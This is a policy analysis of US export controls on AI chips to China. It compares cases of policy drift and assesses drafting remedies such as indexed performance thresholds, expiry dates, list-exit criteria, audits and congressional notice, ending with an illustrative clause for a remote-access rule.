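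### Agreement on the rule but not on its purpose

ChinaTalk describes the chip rules as a bargain among American agencies, American industry and foreign governments, especially Japan and the Netherlands. The bargain produced more than 200 pages of rules that everyone could "agree" to. A lifting condition would have forced these groups to state what they had agreed the rules were for.

BIS explained the December 2024 controls on memory chips partly by citing the danger of AI-assisted weapons, while CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes their goal as, "unsurprisingly, to degrade China's AI industry." People with either aim could support the ban, but they could not easily agree on when to end it, because proof that China's weapons laboratories no longer used the chips would satisfy only those worried about weapons.

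The confusion continued under Trump. *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, finds it unclear whether his policies were meant for bargaining, raising revenue or keeping the American lead. In November 2026 BIS publicly attributed the remote access rule to other agencies. Tang and Tran ask what end state the controls are meant to produce and how to measure success.

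Disagreement can also lead to lifting conditions, as in Sanders's data centre bill, which gave each group of supporters its own. Lutnick didn't need the agreement of the departments that review ordinary licences to send the Anthropic letter, so a need for compromise can't explain why he didn't specify when the restriction would end.

### Blame for loosening too early

If an official lifts the control on a chip and it turns up in a Chinese weapon, critics will know whom to blame. Keeping the control too long leads to lost sales and slower research, but few people can trace those to one decision.

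The evidence that this affects drafting is indirect, but much of the public criticism has been about controls being too weak or being relaxed. The Congressional Research Service describes complaints that BIS was slow to list Chinese firms and strengthen its controls, and concern in Congress over the H20 approval. In its audits of the 1990s computer limits, GAO mainly examined whether officials had justified raising them.

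The Anthropic order is the clearest exception. It lasted only 18 days. Millions of users had lost a product overnight and knew who had taken it away, and CEPA criticised the government for hurting the people who defend computer networks, angering Europeans and helping Chinese competitors. Chipmakers and foreign governments also complained loudly about the Diffusion Rule. Fear of blame probably protects a control best when the people it harms are foreigners or don't notice the harm.

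### The case for leaving conditions out

A government may have good reasons to leave its conditions for lifting a restriction unspecified. One is that companies and rival states can game a published test. Nvidia designed chips to fall just under two sets of limits, and the Congressional Research Service reports that a Chinese memory maker recalculated its chips' features to do the same. Members of a working group run by Tang and Tran's institute noted that if a customer could split a sensitive job across ten clusters, officials might have to set the threshold ten times lower. A rival could likewise meet the wording of a lifting condition while continuing the conduct that prompted the restriction.

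Regulators also find it hard to predict how technology will change. In 2022 BIS did not anticipate how much memory speed would matter, so a lifting condition written then might have released the wrong chips. Finally, leaving the conditions for repeal open gives the government more room to bargain. If BIS had promised to repeal the affiliates rule only when listed companies stopped using subsidiaries, Washington would have had less to offer when China restricted rare earths.

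Most of the gaming in these cases involved thresholds, which BIS must publish anyway so that exporters know what they may sell. Governments can also cheat on lifting conditions, and Iraq's secrecy shows how hard it is to prove that a weapon no longer exists. But inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges, and government testers could check Anthropic's new classifier. The risk of gaming is a reason to choose conditions that outsiders can verify and to keep the power to restore a control. The same risk is a serious obstacle to any condition about how China's armed forces use chips.

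Uncertainty about technology affects open-ended rules too, as the outdated computer limits of the 1990s showed. A drafter who can't predict the next five years has a reason to make a rule temporary, as BIS did with its rule on satellite-image software.

The leverage argument has the best recent evidence, because Washington did obtain rare earths. The argument is weaker when the aim is to change a target's conduct. Hedman's result on clear termination requirements is evidence against it in such cases, and Iraq had less reason to cooperate once compliance no longer promised relief. Leverage can also shrink with use, and Tang and Tran warn that extra conditions on American chips may shorten the time China depends on them.

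Friendly countries also look for alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation, where one state controlled a system that everyone needed, so even its allies built their own. They argue that assurances in such cases are never fully credible, so a published lifting condition would only partly reassure allies.

Leaving a control's terms open for leverage also detracts from its original purpose. If officials leave the terms open so that they can trade the control later, bargaining has become one of its purposes, and unless they say so openly, its goals have drifted.

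Omitting lifting conditions is easiest to defend in the first days of an emergency or during a short negotiation. It is much harder to defend for the chip rules, which are now in their fifth year.

### The cases compared

In the table, "open change" means that a government announced a new policy instead of letting the old purpose slip.

| Case | Purpose stated | What changed | Exit terms | Adaptation or drift |
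|---|---|---|---|---|
| China chip rules, 2022–24 | Slow China's military modernisation | More chips, countries, memory and tools | None; reviews without dates | Mostly adaptation; the tool controls and company listings lean towards drift |
| H20, 2025 | Keep chips out of Chinese supercomputers | Released after three months; revenue share | None | Adaptation, then drift towards trade and revenue |
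| H200 rule, 2026 | Keep China's computing from exceeding America's | Denial became case-by-case review | None | Open change; the revenue aim is closer to drift |
| Affiliates rule, 2025 | Stop listed firms buying through subsidiaries | Suspended in return for rare earths | None for the rule; its suspension ends on 10 January 2027 | Adaptation, then closer to drift |
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Prevent diversion while sharing AI's benefits | Never enforced; repealed in 2026 | Larger quotas for security commitments | Open change |
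| Remote access rule, 2026 | Stop firms getting round chip controls by renting | Control now depends on later use | None known | Mostly adaptation |
| Anthropic order, 2026 | Not explained; cited foreign military intelligence | Ended in commitments on future models | None; lifted after 18 days | Probably drift |
| Computer limits, 1990s | Limit adversaries' computing power | Industry forecasts came to set the limits | None | Drift |
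| Encryption, 1990s | Protect foreign intelligence gathering | Used to promote key recovery | Looser limits for firms that committed to key recovery | Drift |
| Satellites, 1998 | Keep missile technology from China | Congress narrowed the law in 2013 | None | Open change |
| Jackson-Vanik, 1974 | Freer emigration | Members of Congress added unrelated demands | Clear test, but only Congress could end it | Drift |
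| Satellite-image software, 2020 | Deny a possible military or intelligence advantage | Apparently lapsed in 2023 | One-year expiry, renewable | Neither |
| EU training threshold, 2024 | Identify models with systemic risk | Number unchanged while training runs grew | Commission must update it "when necessary" | Drift if the number stays fixed |

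## Which drafting choices reduce drift

BIS can delete a clause from its own rules as quickly as it wrote it, so drafting alone can't stop a determined government from changing a rule's purpose. But good drafting can make the change visible and specify who has to justify it.

Drafters also need to separate two promises, because a clause can contain either one without the other. One is that BIS must lift a control once a condition holds, which limits growth by making it harder for the control to outlive its purpose. The other is that BIS may lift the control only when the condition holds, which limits loosening by preventing officials from suddenly trading the control away.

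### One purpose, with a measure of success

A single stated purpose makes it harder to swap in a new justification later, because anyone can compare licences and amendments with the original purpose. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SCALE Act* (2026), a bill on chip sales to China, lists seven aims, and some of them conflict. One is to crowd out Chinese chipmakers by filling their home market with American hardware, which requires large sales. But sales would have to stay small to meet another aim, keeping adversaries' total computing power well below America's. An official could therefore defend almost any number of licences by citing whichever aim fits.

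A rule that states a purpose also needs a measure tied to that purpose. Gupta and Reddie propose basing hardware limits on "live" benchmarks, which evaluators would keep updating to test whether AI systems can do specific harmful things.

A more direct measure appears in a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would write chip controls into law and give Congress notice of licences. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the defence secretary would report every year on how China's armed forces use AI, including how they exploit American and allied chips. The main report would be unclassified. Its subject is close to the concern BIS stated in 2022, but no licensing decision would depend on the findings, so the controls would stay as they were even if three reports in a row showed no military use of American chips.

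A stated purpose therefore does little unless other clauses refer to it, as the reversal on the H20 showed.

### Limits that move with the best chip

Indexing a threshold reduces policy drift, in which a limit stays the same while its effect changes. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* points out that the October 2022 rule treated 16- and 14-nanometre logic chips as advanced when leading manufacturers had already reached 7 and 5 nanometres. It recommends regular updates, a standing technical advisory process and a sliding scale. Indexing the threshold with a formula would make the updates automatic.

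The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could replace its fixed total processing performance (TPP) limit of 4,800 with one quarter of the TPP of the best chip on sale. The table leaves out performance density and memory.

| Best chip on sale | Fixed limit | Fixed limit as a share of the best chip | Indexed limit | Is an A100 (4,992) controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, about 15,800 | 4,800 | 30% | 3,950 | Yes, under both |
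| B200, about 36,000 | 4,800 | 13% | 9,000 | Only under the fixed limit |

The indexed limit starts out stricter and ends up looser. It always keeps the buyer's best chip at a quarter of the seller's. If performance doubles every 1.43 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a chip falls below the limit after

log₂(4) × 1.43 ≈ 2.9 years

so the choice of one quarter is really a choice of how long to hold each chip back. This is the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected, written as a formula.

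An index also limits sudden loosening if Congress puts it in a statute. The January 2026 limit of 21,000 was 58 per cent of a B200's score. A rule capping exports at a quarter of the best chip's score would have set the limit at 9,000 and kept the H200 out of China.

The formula can raise the limit too much if it uses a poor measure of performance. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of about 54,000 because it is very fast at 4-bit arithmetic, but on Nvidia's figures its 16-bit speed is about the same as the B200's. Its launch would have raised the indexed limit from 9,000 to 13,500, even though the 16-bit arithmetic used in much AI training had not become faster. BIS could reduce such jumps by using 16-bit performance alone, or by averaging the best chips of the past two years.

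Like the EU's training threshold, an index suits only some purposes. It doesn't suit a control meant to prevent warhead design, because a chip good enough for that work remains good enough after Nvidia sells a better one.

### Limits that move with what China can make

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wants to index the limit to Chinese chips instead. In July 2025 he asked for a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above China's own capability, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). A month later he developed the idea into a "rolling technical threshold" in a letter (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He argued that a limit based on American chips, such as half the performance of the best one, would let Chinese AI advance much faster than it could on Chinese hardware.

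The SCALE Act would set the ceiling at 110 per cent of the best chip that China makes in volume. To count, a model must be in steady production and able on its own to meet at least 25 per cent of the restricted buyers' combined annual demand. Chinese-designed chips made abroad don't count. The commerce secretary would reset the ceiling every year.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Moolenaar's letter calls China's leading AI chip, shows how this would work. Published estimates put its 16-bit speed at about 780 trillion operations per second, so

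780 × 16 × 1.1 ≈ 13,700

The bill's limits would exclude the H200. They would probably also exclude the H20, despite its much lower TPP, because they cover memory bandwidth too. The 910C's bandwidth is reportedly 3.2 terabytes per second, which gives a ceiling of about 3.5, and the H20's is 4.

The two indexes soon diverge:

| Situation | A quarter of the best American chip | 110% of the best Chinese chip |
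|---|---|---|
| B200 (36,000) against 910C (12,480) | 9,000 | 13,700 |
| American chips double, China's stand still | 18,000 | 13,700 |
| China's chips double, American ones stand still | 9,000 | 27,500 |
| 910C doesn't count as Chinese-made | 9,000 | Set by an older chip, or no sales |

When China catches up, a threshold indexed to American chips makes US companies withhold chips no better than the ones Chinese buyers can get at home. When China falls behind, the same threshold lets Chinese buyers import a performance gain they could not have achieved alone. A threshold indexed to Chinese chips avoids both problems, and it fits BIS's 2023 explanation that the agency was controlling items China needed and did not make.

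It depends on disputed facts, however. Moolenaar argued in December 2025 that Huawei's flagship chip was made in Taiwan and South Korea, according to House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025). If he is right, the chip drops out of the calculation. The volume test is just as uncertain. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026. If they were all one model and Huawei kept up that pace, it would ship about 1.14 million in a year, enough to pass the test only if annual demand were below

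1.14 million ÷ 0.25 ≈ 4.6 million chips

US companies asked to send China 3.4 million chips in about six months, so demand may well be higher.

If no Chinese chip qualifies, the bill requires BIS to refuse every application. This could make the policy swing back and forth. American sales would shrink Huawei's market share until its chip no longer qualified, and the sales would have to stop. Huawei's share would then grow until its chip qualified again and American sales could resume. A separate clause forbids the secretary to lower the ceiling without identifying a specific threat, and nothing in the bill reconciles that clause with the requirement to refuse every application.

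A cap on total computing power might leave the rolling threshold with almost no effect. BIS would presume denial of any licence that took adversaries' AI hardware, domestic and foreign, above 5 per cent of the hardware in the United States. Moolenaar's letter had proposed 10 per cent. Del Sozzo and colleagues put Chinese companies' production capacity at 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, and China also has years of imported chips, so the cap could be reached on the day it takes effect.

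The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) describes the system as predictable. But the bill caps the sales BIS may approve and expressly does not direct the secretary to decontrol anything or approve any licence, so it limits loosening of the controls much more than their growth.

### Expiry dates and who has to act

An expiry date forces anyone who wants to keep a restriction to renew it. This limits the restriction's growth and gives officials a regular occasion to notice if its original reason no longer applies. Governments usually renew anyway, as the yearly extensions under the 1979 Act showed, so the details of what triggers expiry matter a great deal.

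The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) shows how poor drafting can let an official decide how long a restriction lasts. It would cancel existing licences for advanced chips and impose a "temporary prohibition" until 14 days after the commerce secretary sent Congress a national security strategy, but it set no deadline for the strategy. A secretary who opposed sales could leave it unfinished for years, and one who favoured them could submit a thin document on the first day and resume licensing two weeks later. The June 2026 version renamed the strategy the "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" and still set no deadline.

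That version also added a permanent ban on more powerful chips. The Senate text instead bars sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Only a new law can shorten that period, which prevents sudden loosening. When it ends, supporters of the statutory ban have to win a vote to continue it.

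In 18 months the best chips should be about twice as fast as Blackwell chips, so that is a sensible time to review the ban. But BIS's own licence requirement has no end date and would remain in force after the ban lapsed, so the decision on exports would return to BIS.

### Two BIS lists with different ways off

Criteria for leaving a list give a listed company or country a reason to change its behaviour. They also make it harder for officials to keep that company or country listed for a new reason. BIS has tried such criteria with two lists of foreign companies.

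BIS puts a company on the Unverified List when, for reasons outside the US government's control, it can't complete a check on how the company uses American goods. Exporters then can't use licence exceptions for that company and must obtain a signed statement from it. BIS removes the company once it confirms that the company is legitimate.

The Entity List has a looser test. A committee of government departments can add a company by majority vote if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a significant risk to US national security or foreign policy interests. The company can apply for removal, which requires a unanimous vote, but the regulations don't specify what it must do to succeed.

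BIS took 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List in December 2022 and another 27 in August 2023. The best-known removals from the Entity List came one at a time. In October 2024 BIS removed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, after the company reformed its governance and began leaving countries with poor human rights records. In November 2023 it removed a Chinese police laboratory that it had listed in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang. The removal was part of an agreement with Beijing on fentanyl and had nothing to do with Xinjiang. These examples don't establish a removal rate for either list.

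The clear test is only one possible reason for the difference. Companies on the Unverified List haven't necessarily done anything wrong, so removing them is less risky for BIS. The Chinese government also decides whether American officials can visit Chinese companies. It became more cooperative after October 2022, when BIS announced that it could move a company to the Entity List if its government kept blocking a check. BIS did this to nine Russian companies in December 2022. Diplomacy probably helped too, since the August 2023 removals came a week before Gina Raimondo visited Beijing.

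The Unverified List shows that BIS can write a test that listed companies can pass. But a company may depend on its government to let the inspectors in. The Malaysian government has more control over its own position, so a similar test might work better for the country list in the remote access rule.

### Independent review with published findings

BIS has mostly reviewed its own controls, but an outside reviewer is more likely to ask whether a control still serves its purpose. Triolo notes that the government did no cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 rules.

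Published reviews can expose every form of drift but can't stop any of them, as GAO's audits of the 1990s computer limits showed. Publication still matters because outsiders can't question decisions they don't know about, such as the H200 approvals before November 2026.

Reviewers also need facts from the field. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) identifies BIS's small budget and outdated technology as the main obstacles to collecting them. The paper suggests that BIS accredit private auditors, which it does not do now. It rates physical inspections as effective but expensive, and video inspections as cheaper but easier to fake.

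They also rate highly a method that uses response times. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a server there in less than

2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds

A chip that replies in 5 milliseconds must be within about 500 kilometres. Timing the reply shows where the chip is but not who is using it.

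Inspectors can be deceived. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro sent real equipment to China and left dummy servers with copied serial numbers in its place, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. An inspector who relied on serial numbers would have found full compliance.

### A vote or notice in Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act adapts the procedure Congress uses to review arms sales. According to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, the Commerce Department would send proposed licences to Congress for a 30-day review, and Congress could block them with a joint resolution, as it has been able to block arms sales since 1976. The June 2026 version extends the review period to 60 days for licences submitted in the summer.

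Congress's power to block a licence is limited because a joint resolution needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, and the president would usually support a licence that his own Commerce Department had proposed. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The first House version guaranteed that a resolution would be considered quickly, but the June version left that out. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) includes the 30-day wait in the same clause but not the resolution.

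Notice may therefore reduce drift more than the vote does. The department would have to name the buyer, state the number of chips, and certify that the buyer does not support China's armed forces, intelligence services or surveillance. With such notice, members of Congress could have questioned the 150,000 chips for Tencent before BIS approved them. But the wait applies to licences and not to new restrictions, so it guards only against drift towards looser controls.

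The SCALE Act goes further by letting a single congressional committee block a change to its metrics. This clause would probably fail in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't overturn executive decisions without passing a law. It would also let a committee stop the secretary from modifying or removing a metric, but not from adding one.

Limits written into a statute can become outdated as chips improve, as the computer limits of the 1990s did. The June version of AI OVERWATCH would prohibit chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and BIS could not change that figure until 24 months after submitting the strategy. Performance should grow about 2.6 times in two years, so the limit would fall from 58 per cent of the best chip's performance to about 22 per cent. A former congressman who voted for the 1998 satellite law warns in Townhall that Congress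 is about to repeat that law's mistake and push foreign buyers towards other suppliers.

The choices differ in what they hold back:

| Choice | Checks growth or outdated limits | Checks sudden loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Single purpose with a measure | Yes, if renewals depend on it | Only if licences depend on it |
| Indexed threshold | Yes | Yes, if the formula is in a statute |
| Expiry date | Yes | No, unless it is also a minimum term |
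| Exit criteria | Yes, if removal is compulsory | Only if there is no other way off the list |
| Independent review | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Notice or vote on licences | No | Delays it |

### The bills in December 2026

The annual defence bill has become the main route for new chip controls. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful lobbying campaign to remove a similar measure from the bill. The White House also opposed this year's bills in August, according to Semafor. By November the White House was adding its own provisions on overseas data centres to AI OVERWATCH, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

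On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include three measures in the final text: AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the measures had changed very little. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and Trump had to sign it.

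| Bill | What it would do | Expiry, reporting or review | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar Blackwell-class sales to China and require certifications to Congress for weaker chips | The ban lasts at least 18 months | In the final defence package, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of exported AI chips | No end date reported | In the final defence package, not yet law |
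| SAFE Chips Act | Refuse licences for chips better than those China could already buy | Refusals for 30 months, then a month's notice to Congress of rule changes | Introduced in December 2025, not among the three measures |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS license remote access that could pose a serious security risk | No end date reported | Passed by the House, not law |
| SCALE Act | Set a rolling threshold based on Chinese chips | Yearly reports and yearly reset, no end date | In committee in August |

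Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* groups SAFE Chips with AI OVERWATCH. SAFE Chips' 30-month term resembles the 18 months that senators later chose. The Remote Access Security Act mainly gives BIS a power. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains that BIS would first have to determine that the use of the equipment could pose a serious risk. Such a finding could limit drift if BIS had to publish and renew it.

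The Chip Security Act could be the most useful of these bills for measuring success, since data on chip locations would help officials judge whether other controls still work. The chip industry had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require some cloud companies abroad to use software that can locate its processors for US government audits.

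### An illustrative clause for the remote access rule

BIS could add something like this to the November 2026 rule, with its list of five countries and its threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP for rentals to restricted companies:

> **(a) Purpose.** This rule is meant to stop military, intelligence and weapons users in the restricted countries from using advanced chips abroad that they could not lawfully import. BIS shall not renew it for any other purpose. **(b) Measure.** Each year accredited auditors shall choose at least 300 chips at random from the export records for each listed country and report how many they find working, at the declared site and serving the declared customers. BIS shall publish the results. **(c) Review and expiry.** BIS shall review this rule by 19 August 2028. The rule ends on 19 November 2028 unless BIS publishes a finding, based on the audits, that the purpose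 in (a) still requires it. Each renewal lasts at most two years. **(d) Leaving the list.** BIS shall remove a country within 60 days if two yearly audits in a row account for every chip and its government has answered BIS's enforcement requests within 90 days. A year in which BIS commissions no audit counts as a pass. **(e) Loosening.** BIS may remove a country sooner, raise the threshold or relax its licence review policy only after giving Congress and the public 30 days' notice. The notice shall include the latest audit and anything the United States expects in return.

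The number 300 comes from simple probability. If 1 per cent of a country's chips were missing, the chance of finding all 300 in the sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a clean audit is fairly strong evidence that fewer than 1 per cent have gone. The auditors work from export records because a data centre's own inventory would leave out the chips that never arrived.

In a country with 100,000 H100s, a tolerance of 1 per cent could let smugglers take 1,000 chips, more than the 760 that trigger the rule's threshold. Auditors would need to check about 3,000 chips to lower the tolerance to 0.1 per cent. They would also have to test that the machines work, because the Super Micro case involved dummy servers, and they could still miss a front company that rents on someone else's behalf.

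An official who never wanted to remove Malaysia could send its government requests that nobody could answer in 90 days, or treat a chip that had broken and been scrapped as missing. BIS would therefore need to define which requests count and when a chip is missing. The official could also use paragraph (a), because under military-civil fusion almost any Chinese company might count as a military user. The clause can't settle whether it does, but it would require BIS to publish a finding on the question every two years. Skipping the audits would not help the official, since a missing audit counts in the country's favour.

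A new administration that wanted looser controls could delete the clause in a final rule without asking for comments. Courts would be unlikely to stop it, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of BIS's decisions from ordinary judicial review. The administration could also keep the clause and approve every application, since paragraph (e) covers changes in policy and not individual licences. The 30-day notice in AI OVERWATCH would fill part of that gap for sales to companies based in China and the other countries of concern. An administration that wanted tighter controls could write a separate rule with a different purpose, but it would have to state that purpose openly.

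Congress could make the clause last by enacting it. It would be better to put the audits, dates and notices in the statute and leave the 12 million threshold to BIS, because the number will become outdated sooner than the procedures. Any administration would probably resist paragraph (e) most. If Beijing offered more rare earths in exchange for a suspension of the rule when the trade truce comes up for renewal in January 2027, Washington could still accept, but it would have to announce the terms a month before the suspension took effect.
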